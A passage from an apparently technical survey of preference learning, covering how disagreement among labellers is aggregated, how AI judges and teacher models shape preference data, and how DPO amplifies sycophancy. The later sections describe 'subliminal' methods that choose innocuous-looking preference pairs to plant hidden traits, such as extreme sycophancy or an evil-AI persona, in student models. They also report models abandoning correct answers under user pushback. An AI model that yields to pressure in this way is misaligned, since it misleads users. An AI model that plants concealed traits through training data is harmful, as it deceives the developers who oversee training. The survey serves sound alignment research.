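- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one response to another, the combined ranking must do so too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if an attainable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the combined ranking must be that one.

In the example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, so the pooled ranking of B, A, C violates majority consistency. It satisfies Pareto optimality, as Bradley–Terry scores always do when any response can receive any score. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, where a score is a weighted sum of a response's features, and show that the Bradley–Terry loss and many similar losses can violate both requirements in this setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof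 uses two responses with almost identical features, one of which everybody prefers. The weights that minimise the loss over all comparisons rank the other one higher.

Neural reward models learn their own features, so the theorem applies to them directly only if those features stay fixed. Majority consistency is also a debatable goal, since it would leave out the Pell Grant too. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) nonetheless presents an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than linear Bradley–Terry does, though it needs a faster approximation when there are many responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work in which reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss made the result robust to near copies, like the extra versions of C.

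### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far these methods can fall short of satisfying users on average. They assume that each user assigns every response x a value u(x) between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))). The larger s is, the more consistently users pick the response they value more. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

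If each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least:

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5, this is about 2.5, so in some populations no method can achieve more than about 40% of the best average. The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. At s = 5, a user who values two responses at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, and a user who values them at 1 and 0.5 still does so 92% of the time, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much stronger the first user's preference is.

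Reward-model training and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, their distortion is at least about s for large s, and at most proportional to s². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with s. It has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

These are worst cases, calculated for one prompt at a time, and results for real populations may be much better. They are still a reason to sample pairs carefully, particularly since many developers deliberately pair contrasting responses.

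### Majority vote, averages and full agreement

Ali and colleagues also used their ratings to compare ways of handling disagreement. The three or so people who rated each response disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and repeated their training and scoring with each version:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
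| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating of each response | 22.9 |
| Majority rating, with ties broken at random | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating of each response | 14.6 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. This 8-point difference is more than twice the gap between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting and consensus filtering discard.

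Part of the effect may be due to the amount of data. Requiring full agreement excludes roughly 85% of the responses, which could explain its poor result, and keeping every rating provides about three times as many ratings as a majority vote. But averaging, like a majority vote, leaves only one rating per response, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. The benefit therefore seems to come from using every rater's judgement, whether or not the training data preserves their disagreement.

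The five-point scale also puts majority voting at a disadvantage. Three raters can easily give three different ratings, and breaking the tie at random then amounts to picking one rater, which may be why those two methods scored so similarly. Ties cannot occur when an odd number of labellers choose between two responses, so the 53% figure may not apply to ordinary preference pairs. In a related test, toxicity fell by only 22.5 points when the five options were merged into three, and by only 19.8 when they were merged into two, which also suggests that finer information helps. Toxicity was the only outcome measured, so these results do not show whether the models served dissenting raters any better.

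### Weighting labellers by reliability

Another approach is to estimate which labellers to trust. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has one true preference and that labeller *k* reports it correctly with probability η_k. If *p* is the policy's current estimate that a label is correct, the method's confidence in that label is:

w = p × η_k / [p × η_k + (1 − p) × (1 − η_k)]

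Each RE-PO training step moves the policy's prediction from *p* towards *w*, whereas ordinary DPO moves it towards 1. Suppose η_k is 0.9 and the policy gives a label only a 2% chance of being correct. DPO would give the label a weight of 0.98, while RE-PO would give it about 0.14. RE-PO then updates each labeller's η_k towards the average confidence in that person's labels.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. It also improved on DPO by 3.3 and 7.0 points on two datasets that do not identify labellers, where it treated all the labels as one person's. Much of its benefit may therefore come from discounting implausible labels rather than distinguishing between labellers.

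This approach suits careless errors, but it can wrongly treat lasting disagreement as unreliability. If a dataset held many choices like the one between A and B, the two supporters of B would look unreliable because they consistently disagreed with the majority. If their estimated reliability fell below 0.5, their votes for B would count as evidence for A. The researchers tested whether RE-PO recovers reliability correctly on labels to which they had added artificial noise, so deviations from the original labels were errors by design.

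### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the disagreement by learning a range of scores for each response. In one version of their *distributional preference learning*, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every response. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the loss on a pair in which *a* beat *b* is:

loss = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

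A wide spread in a response's scores indicates that something outside the model's input affects how people judge it. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a model whose input did not identify which set each label came from. By the model's estimate, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone, and 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data reflects the conflict between the two sets of labels.

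The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers used prompts designed to trick assistants into unsafe answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the unsafe answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on both kinds of label did so 25.1% of the time. A second distributional version, which assigns probabilities to a set of possible scores, did so 32.1% of the time when responses were ranked by their mean score. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of their score distribution cut this to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. This caution makes sense when low scores indicate harm, but for matters of taste it would let a small group veto responses it dislikes.

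If the dataset records each labeller's group, a developer can protect groups directly. Coyne describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that prioritises the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. In the choice between A and B, pooled training produces a 60% preference for A. Minimising the loss of the worse-fitted group would produce a 50% preference, because anything higher increases the loss for B's supporters. The developer still has to decide which groups to recognise, and a very small group can have as much influence as a large one.

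### Choosing a policy by its win rate

*Nash learning from human feedback* treats training as a game between two policies instead of giving each response a single score. Each policy's payoff depends on how often people prefer its responses to the other's. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy can beat on average.

In the example, this policy always gives A, which wins a majority against both B and C. Preferences can also form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The policy then gives each response a third of the time. The game uses the win rate for each pair, so comparing one pair more often than another does not change the outcome, whereas it does change a Bradley–Terry score.

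Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about s/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee when each user supplies one comparison. The guarantee holds however the pairs are sampled, and with or without a limit on distance from the reference model. But Nash learning does not always protect minorities. If the only choice were whether to mention the Pell Grant, it would produce the response preferred by the 80%.

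### Personalisation within limits

All these methods produce one policy for everyone. When labellers disagree about taste, a developer could give different users different responses. Movva and colleagues propose doing this only for chosen features, because adapting to users' political views could create echo chambers.

Researchers tested whether adjusting a general model to individual labellers improved its predictions. They used the most divisive feature in the Community Alignment dataset, the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. They first fitted the general model to the labellers who had contributed least. They then adjusted the weight on this one feature for each remaining labeller, starting from the general value and using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the person's other choices by up to 1.1% on AUC, a standard measure of how well a model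 ranks outcomes. When they used only a few conversations per person, it helped to choose conversations whose responses differed most in layout.

The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature and needs little data. Black-box personalisation might predict choices better, but a developer could not easily see what it had adapted to. Neither approach settles questions where a developer wants the same behaviour for everyone, such as whether to help with a dangerous request.

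### How the labellers' role determines the method

Which rule is right depends on why the developer asked people to label the data. Coyne's three roles for labellers, extension, evidence and authority, each give disagreement a different meaning:

| Role | What disagreement indicates | How to combine the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Errors in applying the developers' standards | A majority verdict is usually enough, and developers may overrule it |
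| Evidence about a fact | Errors about the fact | A majority verdict can be enough |
| Evidence about public opinion | The range of opinion being measured | Keep the share of labellers on each side |
| Authority | A conflict between people who are entitled to a say | Majority rule is a starting point, but the choice needs a moral argument |

For questions of fact, a majority vote can be more accurate than a single labeller. If five labellers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 84% of the time. Weighting labellers by reliability follows the same reasoning, so it suits questions about facts and the developers' own standards. A distribution of scores suits public opinion better, because a single verdict of "offensive" would hide a 60–40 split.

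Authority is the hardest case. Coyne notes that people often have reason to accept a majority decision they voted against, especially if they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. That reason is weak for a group that loses every time, so the developer may need to give it extra weight. Group-wise training suits this case, as does *jury learning*, in which a developer decides whose predicted judgements count and in what proportion.

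Coyne recommends separating the qualities being judged and choosing the labellers' role for each. Developers could set the assistant's tone themselves, consult people with relevant knowledge about medication doses, survey the public about offensive language, and let a representative panel decide how to handle political controversies. Ali and colleagues' results offer some support for keeping qualities separate. DPO lowered toxicity by 24 points when they used only toxicity pairs, but by only 16 when they added pairs about emotional awareness. The mixture improved emotional awareness no more than training on that quality alone.

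Labels for separate qualities still have to be combined to train one model, so someone must decide how much each quality counts. Coyne leaves open who should decide, but points out that this choice is already implicit whenever an ordinary pipeline reduces several qualities to a single reward.

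## AI models as judges and as sources of responses

In most open preference datasets, language models write the responses, and other models often decide which response is better. Researchers call these models *teachers* and the model trained on their output the *student*. Using teachers makes it cheap to build hundreds of thousands of pairs, but teachers can also pass on unintended habits, some of which are not visible in any single pair.

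### How developers produce pairs without human labels

In an early method, an AI judge is given a written list of principles and chooses which of two responses follows them better. Anthropic used such a judge to produce the harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI*.

Principles can shape the responses as well as the labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses instructions from UltraFeedback. For each response, it picks helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty at random, then gives the writing model one of 11 *system prompts* (instructions that a developer places before the conversation) for that principle. One of these tells the model to express uncertainty with words such as "perhaps" and "I guess". Two responses may therefore hedge to different degrees because of their system prompts, even if the same model wrote both.

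UltraFeedback's pipeline scores a pool of answers, and *Tulu 3* describes an updated version of it:

1. For each prompt, the developers draw four models at random from a pool, and each model writes a response.
2. GPT-4o rates every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected one.

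The cheapest method skips the judge and assumes that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's, as in delta learning. The data for OLMo 3 Instruct combines this rule with judging:

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Source of the chosen and rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judged | 125,000 | GPT-4.1 picks a winner and a loser from the answers of 23 open models |
| Larger over smaller | 125,000 | Qwen3-32B writes every chosen response, Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one |
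| Multi-turn | 10,000 | Two methods of producing synthetic conversations, 5,000 pairs each |

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OLMo 3 developers found that pairs ranked by an AI judge and pairs that prefer a larger model's response to a smaller model's gave complementary signals, and that neither kind was strictly better.

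### Cost and agreement with human labels

GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost $10,000 for 271,000 prompts with four responses each, or a little under one cent per response. A person earning $15 an hour who spent one minute on each response would cost 25 cents per response, or about $270,000 for the whole set. The larger-over-smaller rule has no judging cost and needs two responses per prompt instead of four.

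It is harder to say how well AI labels match human ones. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 96.7% between the ranking of models on Arena-Hard, which an AI judge produces, and their ranking by human votes on difficult prompts. But a ranking of whole models can be accurate even when individual labels are unreliable. If a judge preferred the better model's answer in only 60% of comparisons, and its errors were independent, Arena-Hard's 500 questions would still be enough for it to put the two models in the right order almost every time.

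For training data, agreement on single pairs matters more. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so an AI judge could disagree with a given person on a quarter of pairs and still predict that person's choices about as well as another person would. GPT-4o's 80.5% agreement with the size rule in the delta learning experiments does not measure agreement with people, because it compares two kinds of automatic label.

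Agreement rates also don't show what kind of errors a judge makes. When many people label a dataset, some of their individual biases cancel out. If one judge labels every pair, or one model writes every chosen response, the same bias recurs throughout the dataset, and adding more data from the same source does not remove it.

### What a fixed pair of teachers gives away

Curci and colleagues work out how far such a leaning can stand in for quality. Take any feature that should not matter, such as the use of bullet points. If the larger model shows it in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller model in a share p_r, a guesser who saw only that feature could identify the chosen response with this accuracy:

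accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. The student can lower its loss by learning to use bullet points, whether or not they improve the answer. The problem can be worse within a subject than the overall average suggests. A feature might be more common in the larger model's answers to mathematics prompts and in the smaller model's answers to coding prompts, so that the two effects cancel in the average. The student can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

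When responses come from a pool of teacher models, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, which weakens the association between bullet points and being chosen. The association remains if better models generally use more bullet points.

Curci and colleagues started with the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which many teacher models wrote the responses and a judge assessed them. They then regenerated the responses using single pairs of models and no judge. The original data raised the student model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. In tests on six other students, the original data raised every average, while response pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B lowered half of them. Adding more teachers, still without a judge, recovered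 part of the loss for most students.

This conflicts with the delta learning results for Tülu 3, where data from the best single pair of teachers worked as well as the judged data. The two studies used different students and teachers, so how well the size rule works probably depends on which two models the developer picks.

### Judges that favour their own students

A judge may also prefer responses that resemble its own. Li and colleagues studied cases where the judge, or a model related to it, had written the training data for the student model being judged. They call the resulting bias *preference leakage*.

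In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Both were base models, so earlier instruction training could not affect the results. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models two at a time, using each of the three models that had written the answers as a judge.

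Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of teacher *i*, and A_i for the average of the two win rates that this student gets from judges *i* and *j*. The leakage score for the two teachers is:

leakage = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (WR(j, j) − A_j) / A_j]

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student's win rate averages 50% and the leakage score is 20%. If the judges agree, the score is zero.

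| Teachers that also judged | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The bias score is large whenever Gemini is one of the two teachers and close to zero when the teachers are GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures disagreement between judges and includes no human verdict on which student was better. A score near zero therefore does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, since they could share the same bias.

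In further tests, the bias grew with the share of a student's data that came from the related teacher, and was largest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. The bias was also stronger on subjective questions. Judges were poor at recognising their own students' writing, so they may simply give higher scores to answers in a familiar style.

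The students in the main experiment learned by imitation, so the percentages do not apply directly to preference optimisation, but the same set-up is common there. If GPT-4o labels the pairs and a related model scores the benchmark, some of the measured gain may come from the student learning to produce responses that model family scores highly. Mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem.

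### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

Teachers can also pass on behaviour that never appears in their responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers asked 49 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, taken from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an order to admit a mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

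For OLMo-3-7B, the rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final reinforcement learning stage. Accuracy on the full MMLU test went from 56.3% to 57.5% during DPO, so the model had not forgotten the answers.

The preference data contains no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact. In all 11, both responses make the requested change and the chosen one is a better answer. The data also doesn't favour agreement in general. An AI judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user expressed. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

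To find the source, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each half of the data separately. The rate was 21% after training on the judged pairs and 35% (38% in the study's detailed results) after training on the larger-over-smaller pairs. When they swapped the labels in the larger-over-smaller half, so that every response from the 0.6-billion-parameter model counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Since the prompts and responses were the same, the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. Swapping the labels is not a practical fix, however, since it also cut MMLU accuracy to 39%, partly because many answers were so long that they hit the length limit before naming an option.

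They regenerated the responses with other teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families and trained 15 more student models. They then predicted each student's sycophancy rate from ln(s_C / s_R). Here s_C is the rate for the teacher that wrote the chosen responses, and s_R is the rate for the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. This single number accounted for 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76).

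The correlation is strong, but some individual results do not fit it. The table shows four pairs of teachers, each with the labels both ways round. The student's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen over rejected | Teachers' rates | ln(s_C / s_R) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |
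| Llama 8B over Llama 1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Llama 1B over Llama 8B | 24.2%, 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |

In most families the larger model is also more sycophantic, so a student could be learning something else that comes with size. The OLMo 2 teachers help separate sycophancy from size, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and the student became more sycophantic when that model's responses were chosen. In the last two rows, however, preferring Qwen3-14B's responses doubled the student's sycophancy rate, even though Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B. The teachers' sycophancy rates therefore predict the outcome well on average but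 cannot be the whole cause.

The result held for another student model. Training on Tülu 3's own judged data had lowered its sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. But when Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts and used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B as teachers, DPO raised the rate to 27%.

All these figures come from objections that do not name an alternative answer. In a separate test, when the user insisted on a particular wrong option, OLMo-3-7B gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The model therefore already yielded to specific pressure after SFT, and DPO made it yield to vaguer pressure too. The study covers only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation, so the results may differ for larger models and other forms of sycophancy.

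### Why a contrast passes on more than imitation

When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model to imitate only the chosen responses, its rate rose to 21%, less than half as large an increase as DPO produced. Six other losses that contrast better and worse responses (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) all gave rates of 32% or more, so the effect is not specific to DPO.

A student that imitated Qwen3-32B perfectly would hardly change how often it gives in to objections, because Qwen3-32B gives in to 13.6% of them and the student already gives in to 12.5%. A contrastive loss instead rewards whatever the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected teacher. Qwen3-32B, the chosen teacher, gives in more than 20 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected one, so the loss rewards giving in even though neither model does so very often.

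The formula for the best DPO policy, from the section on paired responses, gives a prediction here if the two teachers' probabilities replace the chosen and rejected frequencies. As a rough illustration, if the formula held for conversations in which the user objects, then at β = 1 the student's rate would rise from 12.5% to about 79%, or fall to about 0.5% with the labels reversed. The measured rates moved in the same directions, but the rise was much smaller.

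However, the formula covers only prompts in the data, which has almost no conversations of this kind. The student must have learned the difference between its teachers from ordinary answers and then applied it to objections. The contrastive loss explains why a difference between teachers matters more than the level of either one, but not how the difference carries over to a new situation.

### Brand choices that the data never mentions

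*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) found a similar gap between the data and the result in brand recommendations. Most models answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but tend to choose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. Parikh tested 102 models in 42 product categories. In 26 categories, the brand that models most often picked differed from the one they most often named. They usually moved from a market leader to a specialist, such as from Chrome to Firefox.

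To see where this taste comes from, Parikh compared the published stages of three open models. Each stage received a list containing the brand usually named, the brand usually picked and a third option. The reply began with "I'd pick", and Parikh recorded the probability of each brand as the continuation. The table shows how far DPO moved the choice towards the brand usually picked, measured against the brand usually named:

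| Model | Change during DPO (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +16 | 7 to 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +11 | 6 to 16 |

The choice stayed close to the base model's after SFT and changed with DPO, and the later reinforcement learning did not reverse the change. Yet when Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice in these categories, the chosen responses named the picked brand only three times and the rejected responses once. DPO seems to have strengthened an association that the base models already had. Given the start of a sentence recommending a good web browser, Tülu 3's base model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples.

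The change went beyond brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The data was probably not designed to promote pesto, so the model may have learned a general preference for less obvious answers. Consistent with this, DPO tended to raise the probability of brands that were less likely under the base model, although the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.23).

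Parikh suspects that the judges are responsible. GPT-4o rated all the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, so he looked at categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from Tülu's base model. In these, DPO moved Tülu 3 towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. He had to use the current GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that rated the data. Models from every major laboratory also tend to agree on the picked brands, so Tülu 3 could simply have moved towards the brand that models in general favour.

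The study has other limits:

- For OLMo 3 7B, the model with the largest change in probabilities, the answers that it actually gave when sampled shifted during reinforcement learning, not during DPO.
- OLMo 3.1 32B had already begun to shift during SFT when it answered directly without a list.
- All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their recipe.
- The questions are one line long and give no personal details, unlike many real requests for advice.
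- The search for brand names could not detect indirect associations elsewhere in the data.

The first of these matters most for working out when the change happened, because a shift in probabilities affects users only once it changes what the model writes.

### How ordinary pairs can add up to a trait

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a general account of how preference pairs can teach a model something that none of the pairs mentions. Their account starts with the effect of a system prompt. Telling a model that it loves owls causes tiny but non-random shifts in how likely it is to write different responses, even on subjects unrelated to owls.

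The account assumes that these shifts have a simple structure. Each system prompt *s* corresponds to a vector φ(s), and each prompt *p* with a response *r* corresponds to a vector ψ(p, r), such that:

log π(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

This is why the account is called *log-linear*. In *Lecture 20*, notes on a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, Syla and Li (2026) report that vectors with about 10,000 coordinates already capture much of the behaviour of real models. The trait that the system prompt *s* describes is the direction φ(s) − φ(∅), where φ(∅) stands for having no system prompt. Training on a preference pair pushes the model in the direction ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻), where r⁺ is the chosen response and r⁻ the rejected one. Almost every pair will point very slightly towards the trait or away from it.

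One can measure this for a pair without knowing the vectors, by checking how much the system prompt increases a model's preference for the chosen response:

score = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

*Logit-linear selection* keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them without the system prompt. A slight push towards the trait from each pair is enough if there are many pairs. For example, if each of 25,000 pairs pushes the model by 0.05 towards the trait and by 1 in a random direction, the pushes towards the trait add up to 1,250, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave a total of about 158.

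Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the method on ordinary preference data, after removing pairs directly related to the trait. The selected pairs could make a student favour a particular animal, adopt the persona of an evil ruler, or tend to reply in a language that did not appear in the data. The same pairs also worked on students with a different architecture from the model that scored the pairs.

The account also assumes that fine-tuning leaves the vectors ψ(p, r) mostly unchanged and moves only the model's default position φ(∅), and that different models share roughly the same vectors. Syla and Li present both assumptions as working hypotheses. If both hold, training on such pairs brings out a tendency the student already has, much as a system prompt would, and adds no new information.

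### Tests of the account

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the test with more worrying traits. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 740,000 public preference pairs against a system prompt for extreme sycophancy, and again against one for an evil AI. DPO on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, compared with DPO on a random subset, increased the intended trait in that model and in four unrelated ones. The researchers also searched for system prompts that fitted the selected pairs. For almost all the trained models, at least one search produced a text that described the trait.

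Preference labels alone can also pass a trait from the judge to the student. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number sequences in answer to each prompt. A judge with a system prompt about loving cats then ranked the sequences by how much that system prompt raised their probability. Training the student with DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked sequences made it more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, and reversing the labels made it less likely. Each pair gave the student only one bit of information from the judge. The effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas. The student and the judge were copies of the same model, and the main experiment used the judge's probabilities, whereas most developers ask a judge for a written verdict.

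Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that keeping the student close to its starting point can strengthen such effects, although a developer might hope it would suppress them. When they trained students on selected pairs with DPO, a larger β, which keeps the student closer to its starting point, strengthened the hidden trait, and with a small β the trait did not appear. The effect was strongest in a related experiment without preference pairs, in which students imitated number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. When asked about their favourite animal, students named the cat in 3% of answers if training could change every parameter freely, and in 87% if it could make only a very restricted change to each weight matrix. Feng and colleagues suggest that a hidden trait is a simple way to fit many examples at once, so a student with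 little freedom to fit them individually is more likely to adopt it.

Logit-linear selection failed when Blank and colleagues applied it to the larger-over-smaller half of OLMo 3's data. They used a system prompt about yielding to social pressure, which made the SFT model change its answers 16 points more often. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, however, were at most 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs. The same method worked on an older dataset that many teachers had contributed to. Blank and colleagues attribute the failure to the signal in OLMo 3's data being spread thinly over all the pairs, so that no subset is much stronger than the rest. Attempts to filter out sycophancy also failed, as a later section describes.

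### Explanations that remain open

For sycophancy, the main uncertainty is which difference between the teachers the student learns. It could be a readiness to defer to the user, as the correlation across teachers suggests, or something that usually accompanies it, such as closer attention to instructions. Six of the 11 objections include an order to correct the answer, try again or acknowledge the mistake, and a student that had learned to follow instructions more closely might obey. This would also fit the awkward result for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, if the larger model follows instructions better. Comparing objections that give an order with those that only express doubt would help to distinguish these explanations.

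It is not yet known whether a trained model's brand preferences come from the judge or from the models that wrote the responses. Relabelling the same responses with a judge that recommends different brands, then training again, would distinguish the two. Magistrali and colleagues have shown that labels alone can in principle pass on a judge's preferences, but only with number sequences and a judge built to be biased.

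Researchers also disagree about how models pass on hidden traits in general. Anthropic reports that students did not reliably pick up a teacher's favourite animal from number sequences when the two had different base models, which suggests that the signal was specific to one model. Selected preference pairs do transfer traits between unrelated models, and in OLMo 3's case the teachers and the student came from different families. The two effects may have different causes. Feng and colleagues list several proposed explanations for the number-sequence effect, including accidental links between tokens and a few rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Some researchers argue that a careful reader can still find traces of the trait in ordinary text. The log-linear account could apply to all these cases, but it describes the structure of the model's probabilities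 and does not explain what inside the network produces it.

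## Length, agreement and other unintended lessons

A model can learn unintended lessons from human choices too. A preference label records which response the labeller preferred but not why, so training rewards any feature that predicts the label, even one the labellers would not accept as a reason for their choice.

A model can learn a feature that the labellers didn't care about but that often accompanies what they wanted. Thorough answers tend to be long, so if labellers always pick the more thorough answer, length predicts their choices. Sometimes the feature does sway the labellers, even if they would deny it. A person may pick the reply that flatters them and sincerely say they chose it for its clarity. The two cases need different remedies. Adding pairs in which the shorter answer is the more thorough one can separate length from thoroughness, but more labels from people who respond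 to flattery would still favour flattering replies.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose that responses agreeing with the user win 55% of comparisons against responses that are equally good in every other way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement is then worth a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. By the closed-form optimum derived earlier, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20/β). For a reference model that agrees 10% of the time, this gives:

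| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Rate of agreeing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

The reward model in this example predicts the labellers' choices exactly, so the increase comes from the optimisation. When β is small, the optimisation turns a small difference in score into a large difference in probability.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs have limited data and often stop early. In the experiments on teacher models, a similar formula predicted a much larger rise in sycophancy than occurred. The calculation also gives every agreeing response the same advantage. If agreeing means endorsing a falsehood, labellers who notice will often prefer the correction, which shrinks or reverses that advantage.

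### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Let A be 1 if a response endorses a false belief that the prompt states or implies, and 0 if it doesn't. With β as defined earlier (they use its inverse), the optimal policy's rate of endorsement differs from the reference model's by:

change = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

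The covariance is over the reference model's own responses. Write p for the reference model's rate of endorsement, m₁ for the average of exp(r/β) among its endorsing responses, and m₀ for the average among the rest. The formula then becomes:

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Training therefore amplifies sycophancy exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀, that is, when endorsing responses are over-represented among those with high rewards. With p at 10% and m₁ at 7.4 times m₀, the change is 35 percentage points, as in the table. If a model almost never endorses the false belief, p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so the change is small.

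When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Shapira and colleagues trace these averages back to the labels. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, endorsing responses have the higher average reward exactly when:

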